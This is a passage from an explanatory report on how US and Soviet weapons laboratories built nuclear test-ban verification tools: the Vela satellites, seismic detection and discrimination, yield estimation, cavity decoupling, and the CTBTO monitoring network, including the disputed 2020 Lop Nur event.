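# How nuclear weapons laboratories built arms control verification technology, and what it suggests for AI developers

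## What arms control verification is and why weapons laboratories did it

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that states may test, build or deploy. Verification consists of the measurements, inspections and judgements that one party uses to decide whether another is keeping the agreement. Many of the instruments for verifying nuclear agreements came from the weapons laboratories, the institutes that designed the bombs. These were Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia in the United States, and Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70 in the Soviet Union.

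Only part of verification is technical. In 1990, when a treaty to cut long-range nuclear missiles was close to signature, the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office that served the US Congress, published *Verification Technologies*. The report divided verification into monitoring the other side's forces, judging whether the monitors had seen something illegal or merely ambiguous, and deciding how to respond. The laboratories worked mostly on monitoring, while governments remained responsible for judgement. When a US president submits a treaty to the Senate, the State Department must supply a formal assessment of verification, as The Foreign Service Journal (2009) explained, and the intelligence agencies will probably add their own assessment of monitoring.

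The Office of Technology Assessment found no objective or quantifiable answer to how much verification is enough. *The politics of verification*, a 1985 chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), put "adequacy" and "trust" at the core of the problem and called both essentially political. Most American policymakers agreed that a system should at least be able to catch a militarily significant violation in time for the United States to react, but they agreed much less on which violations were significant. Monitoring can also deter violations, because a government that fears exposure may keep to the rules even where inspectors would have missed a violation. A system can therefore be useful when it is far from certain to catch every violation.

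### The four jobs

The host is the party whose site or object is examined, and the inspector is the party that examines it. A verification system must do four things.

If a treaty bans a kind of nuclear test, verification requires sensors that can detect one from far away, usually without the host country's help. Most of the difficulty is in distinguishing a test from natural background signals. According to DeLand's *Nuclear Arms Control at Sandia* (2015), the builders of the American Vela satellites, first launched in 1963 to watch for tests, had to fit electronics with the power of a room-sized computer into a package of under 500 pounds, and the electronics had to tell radiation from a nuclear blast apart from natural radiation.

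When an agreement allows an activity up to a limit, verification has to measure the activity, because knowing that it took place is of little use. Accuracy then matters more than sensitivity. Under a cap of 150 kilotons on underground tests, for example, the inspector needs to know the yield, the energy the explosion released. If the measurement can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, a reading of 150 kilotons fits any true yield from 75 to 300, and the inspector can't tell a permitted test from one at twice the limit.

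Verification has to give an inspector evidence that declared objects are what the host says they are, for example that a missile is of a permitted type or that a sealed container holds a warhead. Missiles are easier to confirm because an inspector can measure their length and diameter, although the Soviet Union had one banned and one permitted missile of very similar dimensions. Warheads are much harder. As Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, past US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties counted missiles, submarines and bombers, and dealt with warheads indirectly through agreed counting rules. The laboratories therefore developed much of their equipment for warhead authentication (confirming that a declared warhead is one) before any treaty would use it.

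It must also protect the host's secrets, which complicates the other three jobs because a measurement detailed enough to convince the inspector may also show how the host builds its weapons. DeLand's design aims for verification equipment include protecting sensitive information unrelated to the treaty, detecting tampering, and limiting disruption at the site. She adds that both sides need to be sure that a device performs its monitoring function "and nothing else".

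Protecting secrets makes verification more expensive as well as less accurate. The Office of Technology Assessment listed the loss of sensitive information to Soviet intelligence as the first major drawback of inspections on American soil and the financial burden as the second, and noted that most of the spending would go on reducing the first. The agency that carried out American inspections under the 1987 missile treaty had direct costs of about $40 million a year. Preparing tens of American sites for Soviet visitors might have cost a few hundred million dollars, and preparing many hundreds could have cost tens of billions. Because of that expense, "anytime, anywhere" inspections looked impractical to the Office.

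### The treaties

Seven agreements set most of the laboratories' tasks. The years are when states signed each agreement or when it opened for signature.

- 1963, Limited Test Ban Treaty: no nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space or underwater. Each side had to spot such tests from afar.
- 1968, Non-Proliferation Treaty: states without nuclear weapons undertook not to acquire them. Inspectors had to check that nuclear material in civilian use stayed there.
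- 1974, Threshold Test Ban Treaty: no US or Soviet underground weapons test above 150 kilotons. Each side had to estimate the yield of the other's tests.
- 1976, Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty: the same cap for single explosions outside the weapons test sites, such as those for excavation. Each side had to estimate yields, including those of separate charges fired in a group.
- 1987, Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty: no US or Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors had to watch the destruction of existing missiles and check that factories made no more.
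- 1991, Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START): at most 1,600 deployed long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads on each side. Inspectors had to check numbers, types and the count of warheads on each missile.
- 1996, Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT): no nuclear explosions anywhere, for military or civilian purposes. Monitors have to detect small underground tests, including ones that a state tries to hide.

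The last of these is still not in force. Gungor's *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban* (2026) reports that 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it by late August 2026. But the treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine states: the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel signed without ratifying; India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Much of the treaty's monitoring network is already running, but Mayhew and colleagues note that on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force. Among the missile treaties, the INF Treaty collapsed in 2019, and the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals had expired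 without a successor by April 2026.

For more than twenty years the superpowers checked each other almost entirely from outside, using their own satellites, radars and other intelligence sensors, which the treaties call national technical means. In the talks that led to the 1963 treaty they had discussed banning all tests, but gave up because they could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. Soviet policy on such inspections changed only in 1986 and 1987. In late August 1987 American inspectors entered Soviet territory to watch a ground exercise of 16,500 troops and 425 tanks, and that December the INF Treaty introduced five more kinds of on-site inspection. From then on negotiators urgently needed equipment that worked at the other side's sites.

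### The laboratories and who paid for them

Los Alamos, in New Mexico, grew out of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. *Aligning the Governance Structure of the NNSA Laboratories* (National Research Council, 2015) describes how the other laboratories began. Sandia split off from Los Alamos in 1949 to engineer the non-nuclear components of weapons. A test site opened in Nevada in 1951. Livermore, in California, opened in 1952 to spur innovation in nuclear design and compete with Los Alamos.

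The US government owns all three laboratories and hires contractors to run them. The University of California ran Los Alamos and Livermore throughout the Cold War, and in 2015 a subsidiary of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin ran Sandia. One federal sponsor, under several names, paid for both the warheads and most of the laboratories' verification research. It was the Atomic Energy Commission from 1946, the Energy Research and Development Administration from the mid-1970s, and the Department of Energy from 1977. Under a 1999 law, the department oversees the laboratories through an agency inside it, the National Nuclear Security Administration.

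The Energy Department spent about $130 million on verification technology in 1990, nearly all of it on work by its own laboratories, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's second *Verification Technologies* report (1991), which covers research management. About $75 million went to monitoring nuclear tests, including $43 million for satellite sensors. About $21 million went to tags, chemical detection and demonstrations, and $13 million to radiation detectors. The Defense Nuclear Agency, part of the Pentagon, spent another $35 million on work by the same laboratories, private contractors and other agencies. The Pentagon also asked for particular devices. In 1983 the Office of the Secretary of Defense had Sandia begin studying how inspectors might monitor the gates and perimeter of a missile factory.

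The Energy Department was reluctant to fund the laboratories' verification work. For fiscal year 1991 it asked Congress for 5 percent less verification money than the year before, and Congress gave it 18 percent more. The laboratories' directors had testified that the request was too small. They wanted the verification budget regardless of their views on particular treaties, though their opposition to test bans is a large part of this history.

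The first Soviet weapons design centre was in the closed city of Arzamas-16, now Sarov. It began in 1946 as Design Bureau No. 11 and produced the first Soviet atomic bomb in 1949, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. It is now called VNIIEF. A second design centre, now called VNIITF, opened in 1955 at Chelyabinsk-70, now Snezhinsk, in the Urals. The Soviet state owned both institutes and ran them through a ministry with the cover name Medium Machine Building. They now belong to Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear corporation.

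### Why the work went to them

The simplest reason is that weapons designers knew what instruments could detect from a weapon. Designing a sensor to recognise a nuclear explosion requires predicting the light, radiation and ground shock it sends out, and before 1963 the people who could do this were those who had been setting off bombs and measuring them. DeLand gives this explanation for Vela, on which Sandia and Los Alamos worked together, drawing on their knowledge of weapons and years of instrumenting tests. Recognising a warhead in a box also takes weapons knowledge, because its radiation depends on the amount, isotopes and arrangement of its plutonium or uranium, and on whatever surrounds them.

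These details are secret, so the work needed people with clearances. In 1991 even the project-by-project breakdown of the Energy Department's verification research was classified, and Congress's analysts could publish only a summary of their main study of START. A university physicist without a clearance could propose a detector but could not learn whether it would work on a real warhead or whether it would reveal too much about the warhead.

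The laboratories also had equipment and sites for testing verification technology. Los Alamos kept a mock-up of a Soviet mobile missile launcher, which staff could load with dummy warheads that matched real ones in shape, density and radiation. Several Energy Department laboratories tested detectors on it. The Los Alamos plutonium plant and its X-ray facility for imaging explosive tests still serve as test beds, according to the National Academies' *MDV at the Department of Energy National Laboratories* (the initials stand for monitoring, detection and verification). Yield gauges had to be tested with real nuclear explosions, which took place at sites where the weapons laboratories already worked.

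The last reason is that hardly anyone else had the money. Few officials expected the Soviet Union to admit inspectors, so before the late 1980s US agencies paid for little outside research on on-site monitoring, except on test detection, yield measurement and the international safeguards on nuclear material. Congress had given the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a small independent body, the task of coordinating research across the government. By 1989 its inspector general was reporting that it had little, if any, influence on other agencies' priorities, and its budget for outside research, which had also supported academics in the 1960s, had fallen below half a million dollars a year. Private foundations took over some of the funding but then cut back as well, and universities found it increasingly hard to work on the subject. When the INF talks suddenly succeeded, the laboratories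 had a stock of technology and staff, and the Office of Technology Assessment judged that they had apparently responded well.

One participant in the policy process also complained to the Office that some of the laboratories' studies were done in isolation, repeated existing work or proposed things that policymakers already knew had no chance of being adopted. The researchers received problems that were not fully specified, and at short notice. Nearly all the money went to work on whatever treaty the administration was then negotiating, so an instrument for verifying a limit that the government did not yet want had little chance of being developed into a complete system.

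### Who else did it

Much of verification happened outside the weapons laboratories. Intelligence agencies gathered most of the evidence on Soviet missiles and bombers. SIPRI's *The technology of verification*, also from 1985, called arms control verification the "junior partner" of military intelligence, which used the same instruments and had the larger budget. The international Group of Scientific Experts, made up of seismologists from many countries, worked out the basic design of the network now used to detect underground tests. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has run its own inspections of civilian nuclear material since the early 1960s, and it used technical tools for checking well before they were used under the arms control treaties. Even so, some of the IAEA's surveillance cameras were based on designs from Sandia, and Los Alamos has trained IAEA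 inspectors for about fifty years.

Much of the published history of the American laboratories' role comes from people who worked there. In *Verification of Nuclear Arms Reductions* (2009), Pregenzer and Dreicer, of Sandia and Livermore, credit the laboratories with a critical role since the 1960s. Roger Hagengruber, a Sandia vice president who had also sat on the panel that advised the Office of Technology Assessment on its two reports, told the Los Angeles Times that detectors from Sandia and Los Alamos had made the 1963 treaty possible (*Nuclear Lab Showcases Mixing Arms Control and Development*). His claim is plausible, since the treaty banned tests only in places that each side could monitor from outside, but it leaves out the diplomats and the dispute over inspections that kept underground tests out of the treaty.

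The Soviet laboratories' role is less well documented publicly. NTI records that VNIITF staff advised on the US–Soviet arms control talks and worked with American counterparts on the joint experiment of 1988, in which each side measured the yield of a test on the other's territory. Under an agreement that ran from 1994 to 2005, Russian and American specialists exchanged unclassified work on warhead authentication and on seals that show tampering. It is much harder to establish how the Soviet institutes divided the work, what it cost and what their designers thought of the treaties than it is for Los Alamos or Sandia, so any account of who built these tools covers the American side more fully.

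## Detecting nuclear tests from a distance

The 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests, which were the hardest to monitor. An explosion in the air gives off light and radioactive debris that travel thousands of kilometres. When a device explodes deep in rock, nearly all of the light and debris stays underground, and the main thing that escapes is a faint shaking of the Earth. Detecting these tests therefore relies mostly on seismology, the study of earthquakes. Analysts have to record a signal, locate its source, decide whether that source was an earthquake or an explosion, and estimate its size.

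### Rainier, Geneva and the Vela programme

Livermore fired the first fully contained underground nuclear test, Rainier, on 19 September 1957. The laboratory exploded a 1.7-kiloton device in a tunnel under a Nevada mesa, mainly to find out whether it could test without fallout. The shot also gave seismologists their first recordings of a deep nuclear explosion whose time, place and yield they knew. The Atomic Energy Commission at first announced that no station more than 250 miles away had detected the shot. It corrected the claim after the journalist I. F. Stone found that a station in Alaska, 2,300 miles away, had recorded it.

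In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva at the Conference of Experts to determine whether anyone could verify a ban on all tests. Ernest Lawrence, the founder of Livermore, was among the American delegates until he fell ill. The experts proposed a control system of about 170 land stations and ten ships. They judged that it could tell most earthquakes from explosions of 5 kilotons or more, and that inspectors could visit the sites of events that remained unclear. For underground explosions, they were extrapolating from a single test, Rainier. The United States fired several more underground shots in Nevada that October, just before a moratorium on testing began. The new recordings showed that an explosion of a given yield made weaker seismic waves than the experts had assumed, so inspectors would have to distinguish it from many more earthquakes of the same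 size.

A panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner recommended a large research effort. In response, the Defense Department gave the work to the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), its office for new technology, on 2 September 1959, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). The programme, called Vela, had three parts. Vela Uniform used seismic methods to detect underground explosions, Vela Sierra used ground-based instruments to detect explosions at high altitude and in space, and Vela Hotel used satellites.

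Seismology alone cost $202 million before 1970, not adjusted for inflation. Much of that paid for building and running large groups of instruments. ARPA's yearly budget for seismic research and new arrays fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979, then rose to $16 million in 1987. Universities received about $6 million a year until 1983, so much of the science came from outside the weapons laboratories. The laboratories dominated the satellite work, which was more expensive. In fiscal year 1997 the Energy Department still budgeted $69.6 million for test-ban research at four national laboratories, including $45.1 million for satellite systems and $11.6 million for seismic methods.

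Vela also paid for the Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network, about 120 stations that the United States equipped with identical instruments in the early 1960s. Earlier stations had used whatever seismographs their owners had, which made their readings hard to compare. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) still rated the network's quality as generally very good, although it recorded on photographic paper and its electronics were obsolete. Universities could also use the recordings, so seismologists without security clearances could check official claims about tests, while few outsiders could check claims about warhead detectors.

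### The satellites

In early 1959, before ARPA took on the work, Los Alamos and Sandia set up a joint group called the Buzzer Committee to find out whether satellites could detect explosions at high altitude or in space. ARPA then funded a Los Alamos physics group to design sensors for X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Nothing absorbs this radiation in empty space, so a satellite can detect it from very far away. X-rays and gamma rays travel at the speed of light and arrive before the neutrons, a sequence that natural sources seldom produce.

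Sandia designed the satellites' logic system and the equipment for testing them before launch. Sandia Lab News (2023) describes a 20-sided craft about five feet tall, with some 40,000 electronic components and solar panels on every side except the one for the rocket exhaust. According to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *NNSA Commemorates 50th Anniversary of First Vela Launch*, the Air Force launched the first pair on 17 October 1963, a week after the Limited Test Ban Treaty took effect, and operators switched off the last one on 27 September 1984. The satellites were nearly ready when the treaty took effect because the two laboratories had begun work on them four years earlier.

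Satellites detect explosions inside the atmosphere by their light, because air absorbs the X-rays close to the bomb. A nuclear explosion in air flashes twice, because the shock wave briefly becomes opaque and hides the fireball behind it. Sandia National Laboratories lists Vela's optical sensors among its own designs. On 22 September 1979 a Vela satellite recorded a double flash over the ocean far south of Africa. A White House panel of outside scientists concluded that it was probably not a nuclear explosion, while many specialists in the weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies believed that it was. Data from other instruments did not settle the question, and it is still disputed.

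### Recording and locating a signal

A seismometer is a heavy mass on a spring inside a frame fixed to the ground. When a seismic wave shakes the frame, the mass stays almost still, and the instrument measures how far the frame moves relative to it. By the 1980s a good seismometer could register a movement of a hundred-millionth of a centimetre, about the distance between atoms. More sensitive instruments would have helped little, because wind, ocean waves and traffic keep the ground constantly moving. To detect a small test, analysts have to separate its signal from this background motion.

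Builders can reduce the noise by choosing a quiet site on hard rock and lowering the instrument down a borehole about 100 metres deep. Analysts can also filter the recording, since noise and signal often differ in frequency. An array, a cluster of seismometers spread over a few kilometres, reduces the noise further. A wave from a distant explosion reaches the sensors one after another, with delays that analysts can calculate from its direction and speed. They shift each recording by its delay so that the signals line up, then average the recordings. Averaging preserves the signal, while the noise varies from sensor to sensor and largely cancels. If the noise at each sensor is independent, averaging N sensors reduces it by a factor of the square root of N, so 25 sensors make the signal stand out about five times better.

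The United States and Norway built an array of that size, called NORESS, north of Oslo in 1984. On 11 July 1985 it recorded an explosion of 0.25 kilotons at the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, 3,800 kilometres away. The signal was about 30 times the noise.

Earthquakes and explosions both send out several kinds of wave. P waves arrive first, and they compress and stretch the rock along their direction of travel, like sound. S waves shake the rock from side to side and travel at roughly half the speed. Surface waves travel through the Earth's outer layers, arrive last and are often the largest on the recording. Within about 2,000 kilometres of the source, stations also record higher-frequency waves that travel through the crust. Because these waves fade with distance, later arguments about hidden tests were largely about whether stations could be placed close enough to record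 them.

The gap between the arrival of the P and S waves gives a rough distance to the source, much as the delay between lightning and thunder does. If P waves travel at about 8 kilometres a second and S waves at about 4, a one-minute gap puts the source about 480 kilometres away. One station can only place the source on a circle of that radius, but circles from three stations meet at a point. In practice analysts solve for four unknowns, the event's latitude, longitude, depth and time, so they normally want P-wave arrival times from at least four stations. They guess a location, calculate when the waves should have arrived, and adjust the guess to minimise the differences from the recorded times.

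The estimated location comes with an ellipse that has a 95 percent chance of containing the event. The 1996 treaty limits an on-site inspection to 1,000 square kilometres, so if the ellipse is much bigger than that, the inspectors may search the wrong place.

For years American analysts underestimated how well their network worked. They calculated an event's magnitude by averaging the readings from every station that detected it. When the event was small, noise hid it at the stations with weak readings, so the average included only the strong readings and was too high. In an example from the Office of Technology Assessment, six stations together give a true magnitude of 4.0. If noise hides the event from the three weakest, the remaining three give 4.5. Researchers did not show until the late 1970s that the smallest Soviet events on record were 0.2 to 0.4 units weaker than their listed magnitudes,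 which meant the network had been detecting explosions about half as large as its operators thought possible.

### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Analysts can distinguish most earthquakes from explosions by their location and depth. Over 90 percent of seismic events in the Soviet Union were too deep for an explosion or in an implausible place for one. Many earthquakes begin tens of kilometres down, where nobody can put a bomb. Analysts can often work out the depth from an echo, the part of the P wave that travels up, reflects off the surface above the source and arrives shortly after the direct wave. Noise or complex crust can blur the echo, however, and the depth of a small, shallow event is often uncertain.

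For the remaining events, analysts use physical differences between explosions and earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so the first movement of the ground should be upward at every station. In an earthquake, two blocks of crust slip past each other, compressing the rock in some directions and stretching it in others, so the first movement is upward at some stations and downward at others. The Geneva experts relied heavily on this difference. It is hard to use on small events because noise easily hides their tiny first movements.

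A more dependable test compares two magnitudes. The body-wave magnitude, written mb, comes from the P wave:

mb = log10(A/T) + B

Here A is the largest vertical movement of the ground in the first few seconds, T is the period of the wave, and B corrects for the distance and depth of the event. Because the scale is logarithmic, one unit means ten times the movement for waves of the same period. The surface-wave magnitude, Ms, uses a similar formula for surface waves. An explosion is compact and brief, so it puts a relatively large share of its energy into short-period P waves. A fault slips over a larger area and for longer, and at the same mb its surface waves are usually several times larger, sometimes ten times. Earthquakes and explosions therefore form separate bands on a graph of mb against Ms.

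The comparison stops working for small events whose surface waves are too weak to measure, even though their P waves are still detectable. The bands can also lie closer together than expected, as they did for North Korea's tests, which produced more surface-wave energy than seismologists had predicted from earlier explosions.

At lower magnitudes, analysts compare P and S waves at high frequencies, using stations within about 2,000 kilometres. Explosions produce mostly P waves and earthquakes mostly S waves, though cracks and existing stresses around a test also produce some S waves. Analysts also compare new recordings with old ones from the same area. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, did this for a magnitude 4.8 event near the Chinese test site, usually spelled Lop Nur. Its waves resembled those of earlier earthquakes in the region more than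 those of past nuclear tests. The comparison was possible because the site has a long record, including ten documented tests between 1990 and 1996 with magnitudes from 4.9 to 6.5 (Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group, 2026).

Blasting in mines is harder to rule out, because a chemical explosion also pushes outward in all directions. Fewer than one industrial blast a year is in the range of 1 to 10 kilotons, by the Office's count, but smaller ones are common. Quarries usually fire their charges about 0.2 seconds apart to break rock more efficiently and reduce shaking nearby, and that pattern may show up in the recording. But its absence doesn't prove that a blast was nuclear, since some mines fire all their charges at once.

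### Estimating the size

Seismologists convert magnitude into yield with a formula that they fit to explosions of known yield. For explosions in hard rock with no empty space around the device, a widely used version, based on the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, is:

mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log10 Y

Y is the yield in kilotons. For 1 kiloton, the logarithm is zero and the magnitude is 4.45. For 150 kilotons, the limit in the 1974 treaty, the logarithm is 2.18 and the magnitude is about 6.08. The yield is 150 times larger but the ground movement is only about 43 times larger, so small errors in magnitude become large errors in yield. A magnitude error of 0.1 changes the yield estimate by over a third, and an error of 0.3 changes it by a factor of 2.5.

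The constants depend on the test site. The Office of Technology Assessment used a rougher rule that 1 kiloton in hard rock gives mb 4.0, but under the Semipalatinsk formula, mb 4.0 means only about 0.25 kilotons. Old, stable rock carries seismic waves well, while young and geologically active regions absorb more of them. Dry, porous rock around the device also weakens the signal. The same magnitude can therefore correspond to yields that differ by a factor of ten. This difference between Nevada and Semipalatinsk led to a long dispute over whether Soviet tests were exceeding 150 kilotons.

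### Decoupling

A state that wants to cheat can try to make the signal smaller. In 1959 Albert Latter and colleagues at RAND, a research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force, proposed firing the device in a large underground cavity. Normally the explosion crushes and melts the rock around it, and the pressure drives a strong wave outward. In a cavity the hot gas fills a much larger space, so the pressure on the wall is lower. If the cavity is big enough, the wall flexes and springs back without breaking. The explosion is then fully decoupled, and only a weak wave escapes.

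The gas pressure depends on the yield divided by the cavity's volume, so the volume needed grows in proportion to the yield, and the radius in proportion to the yield's cube root. A 1-kiloton shot in salt needs a cavity about 25 metres in radius. By the same rule, 5 kilotons needs a radius of about 43 metres and 10 kilotons about 54 metres, which is about 108 metres across, the height of a 35-storey building. Harder rock tolerates more pressure, so a 20-metre radius is enough for 1 kiloton, but salt is far easier to hollow out.

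Roland Herbst, Glenn Werth and Donald Springer worked on the theory at Livermore, which Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb, directed until June 1960. Because the moratorium ruled out a nuclear test, the laboratory's scientists fired chemical explosives in a Louisiana salt mine in the winter of 1959–60, some packed into salt and some hanging in open cavities. The cavities muffled the explosions, but nobody yet knew how well this would hold for a nuclear device, which produces much hotter gas.

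The nuclear trial took place in a salt dome near Hattiesburg, Mississippi. On 22 October 1964 American scientists exploded Salmon, a 5.3-kiloton device, about 830 metres down, which melted and crushed out a cavity roughly 17 metres in radius. On 3 December 1966 they exploded Sterling, a 0.38-kiloton device, inside that cavity. The yields fit a rule of thumb in the Office of Technology Assessment's study that a state needs a 14-kiloton explosion to make a salt cavity large enough to fully decouple 1 kiloton, since 5.3 divided by 14 is 0.38.

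Early theory predicted that full decoupling would make P waves about 200 times smaller at low frequencies, but the Sterling test made them only about 70 times smaller. *Verifying a Nuclear Test Ban*, a 1988 talk to a colloquium of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, gives both figures and puts the reduction at high frequencies at only about 7 times. High-frequency waves therefore provide much more evidence of a hidden test. A decoupled 5-kiloton shot looks like 70 tons packed into rock at low frequencies, but like 700 tons at high frequencies.

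Full decoupling makes the signal from a 1-kiloton shot 70 times weaker, which lowers the magnitude by log10 70, or 1.85, from the formula's 4.45 to 2.6. Some analysts divide the yield by 70 instead and treat the shot as one of 14 tons, for which the formula gives about 3.1. The two answers differ because the slope of 0.75 comes from much larger explosions and may not hold for tiny ones. At either magnitude, the signal is as weak as that of many small earthquakes and quarry blasts. The Office put the equivalent chemical explosion at about 15 tons, and in both the Soviet Union and the United States industry set off hundreds of blasts that size or larger every month.

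Whether a state could exploit this is partly an engineering judgement. Miners could dissolve a salt cavity with water, but for a 1-kiloton test that would take months and leave a large quantity of brine that others might notice. Making the cavity with a 14-kiloton explosion would reveal the plan. The speaker in 1988 added that developing a new weapon took five to ten tests on average, so a cheating state would need a whole secret programme, with cables, canisters and drilling crews. It also couldn't be sure of reaching the full factor of 70.

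The Office took the threat more seriously, but it thought no one could secretly build a big and strong enough cavity for tests above 10 kilotons. Between 1–2 and 10 kilotons, it thought such a cavity was possible in salt with dedicated effort, and monitors would need stations inside the Soviet Union, rules about large industrial blasts and limits on where tests could take place. Below 1 or 2 kilotons, it found no convincing evidence that anyone could reliably identify a decoupled test, one muffled by a cavity, even with an extensive network inside the country. Experts' estimates of the lowest yield they could monitor reliably ranged from 1 to 10 kilotons, depending largely on what they expected negotiators to obtain and how much they trusted high-frequency data.

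Two other ways of hiding a test worried officials less. A country could wait for a large earthquake and test during it, but the earthquake would probably be far away, which makes the test easier to pick out at high frequencies. In one recording from Norway, a Soviet test of about half a kiloton came just over a minute after a large earthquake in the eastern Soviet Union. The test was invisible at the usual low frequencies but stood out clearly when analysts filtered the data for high frequencies. Setting off a decoupled test at the same moment as a large mining blast would hide it better, and the Office regarded this as the main reason for monitoring industrial explosions.

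### Stations for Soviet soil

Monitors could get high-frequency signals only from stations inside the Soviet Union. During the test-ban talks of 1977–80, Soviet negotiators agreed in principle to ten automatic stations on their territory. The stations had to run unattended because the Soviets had always resisted foreign staff at permanent posts, which they regarded as cover for spying.

Sandia designed a prototype seismic station for the Energy Department, which set up copies across North America as the Regional Seismic Test Network, imitating the spacing of ten stations across the Soviet Union. Each station had a torpedo-shaped package about 100 metres down a borehole, containing three seismometers at right angles to one another, three spares, and electronics to process and authenticate the data. Surface equipment supplied power, controlled the temperature and transmitted the recordings,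 in some cases by satellite.

Sandia had to assume that the station's hosts might want to disable it or falsify its data. The seismometers were in a borehole, where they were hard to reach and would record anyone digging towards them. The surface equipment was also protected against tampering, and cryptographic codes let the receiving side check that nobody had altered the data in transit. The hosts could still cut the power or blame a fault, so the Office's requirements included an uninterrupted flow of data and a design that let American monitors detect any interruption.

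The builders also had to choose between single stations and arrays. An array detects weaker signals but costs more, occupies more land and sends far more data. The Office estimated that 30 arrays or about 50 single stations inside the Soviet Union could probably detect events down to mb 2.5, which it equated with a fully decoupled explosion of roughly 1 kiloton. Proposals ranged from 10 stations to 50. The Office gave more weight to identifying events than to detecting weaker ones, because stations outside the country could already detect explosions that they couldn't distinguish from other events. The talks ended without a treaty, and Sandia's stations stayed in North America. In 1986 a private American group became the first to put seismic stations near the Soviet test site.

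### The threshold today

Individual states run their own networks, and the 1996 treaty added a worldwide one, operated by the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 293 of 321 planned stations as certified at the end of 2025, including 45 of 50 primary seismic stations and 110 of 120 auxiliary ones. Other stations detect sound in the oceans and very low-frequency sound in the air.

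Another 73 stations sample the air for radioactive particles, and some of these also look for noble gases such as xenon. Their samples can help show that an explosion was nuclear, which seismic waves alone can't prove. Noble gases don't react with rock, so they can seep out through cracks after an underground test. A small, well-contained test may release none, and detecting the gas doesn't by itself show exactly where it came from.

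In October 2025, after President Trump had said that the United States would resume testing, Floyd claimed in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2025) that the system "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet". He made a narrower claim on 6 February 2026, putting the detection threshold at about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield, and noting that the network had detected all six North Korean tests. That April, according to Rudaw, he told reporters that the organisation was "way less confident" below 500 tonnes.

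In 1988 the Office expected that by 1991 open networks would probably detect and locate a well-coupled explosion of 1 to 2 kilotons anywhere on Earth. Floyd's figure is a quarter to a half of that, though the two estimates may not use the same standard of confidence. The 500 tonnes applies to the system as a whole, which can detect much smaller explosions in some places. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that two specialists at Livermore's Center for Global Security Research, Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin, wrote in 2020 that recordings of past tests at a known site might let the system detect new ones there of a few tons or less.

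A dispute over a tiny seismic event near Lop Nur shows how hard it can be to determine the cause of an event below the threshold. In February 2026 the US government accused China of testing a nuclear device on 22 June 2020 and of using decoupling to hide its tests. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave the magnitude as 2.75 and cited a station in Kazakhstan about 450 miles away. OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that he saw "very little possibility" that the event was anything but a single explosion. China called the accusation groundless.

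CTBTO (2026) confirmed two very small events 12 seconds apart, far below 500 tonnes, and said that its data alone could not establish their cause. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found strong P waves compared with the S waves, as an explosion would produce. But it had only one good station, and natural earthquakes can look the same in such cases. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no sign of a test in satellite images from that day and called the public evidence inconclusive. The Semipalatinsk formula gives a yield of about 5 tons for magnitude 2.75 if the device was packed into rock. With decoupling, the same signal could come from roughly 100 to 700 tons, which would match the American claim about tests in the hundreds of tons. The formula was fitted to much larger explosions, so these estimates show only that the accusation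 is physically possible, and an earthquake would fit the signal just as well.

The range of 100 to 700 tons assumes a decoupling factor of 20 to 40. *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a study by the National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academies, gives this estimate for hard rock. It keeps Sterling's factor of 70 for salt, but China tested at Lop Nur in granite and other rock. Liang also quotes the study's warning that uncertainty about the actual amount of decoupling "would present a difficult technical challenge" to a tester, who could not know in advance how much of the signal would escape.

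Inspectors on the ground could look for radioactive gas, disturbed soil and the cavity left by the explosion, but inspections can't start until the treaty enters into force. To prepare, the CTBTO scheduled a six-week exercise in Namibia for October and November 2026, its third on this scale after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*. The American laboratories continue to work on detecting smaller and better hidden tests. Sandia told a committee of the National Academies in 2020 that it was using an outdoor test facility to study how to detect them, while Livermore was checking its computer models of explosions against field experiments.

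The importance of the gap below 500 tonnes depends on what a state could learn from tests that small. According to the 2012 study, tests under 100 tons could help with weapon safety and simple, low-yield fission designs. Between 100 tons and 1 kiloton, a state could pursue better implosion designs, in which explosives squeeze the nuclear material, and test the performance of compact weapons.

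## Measuring the yield of a test on site

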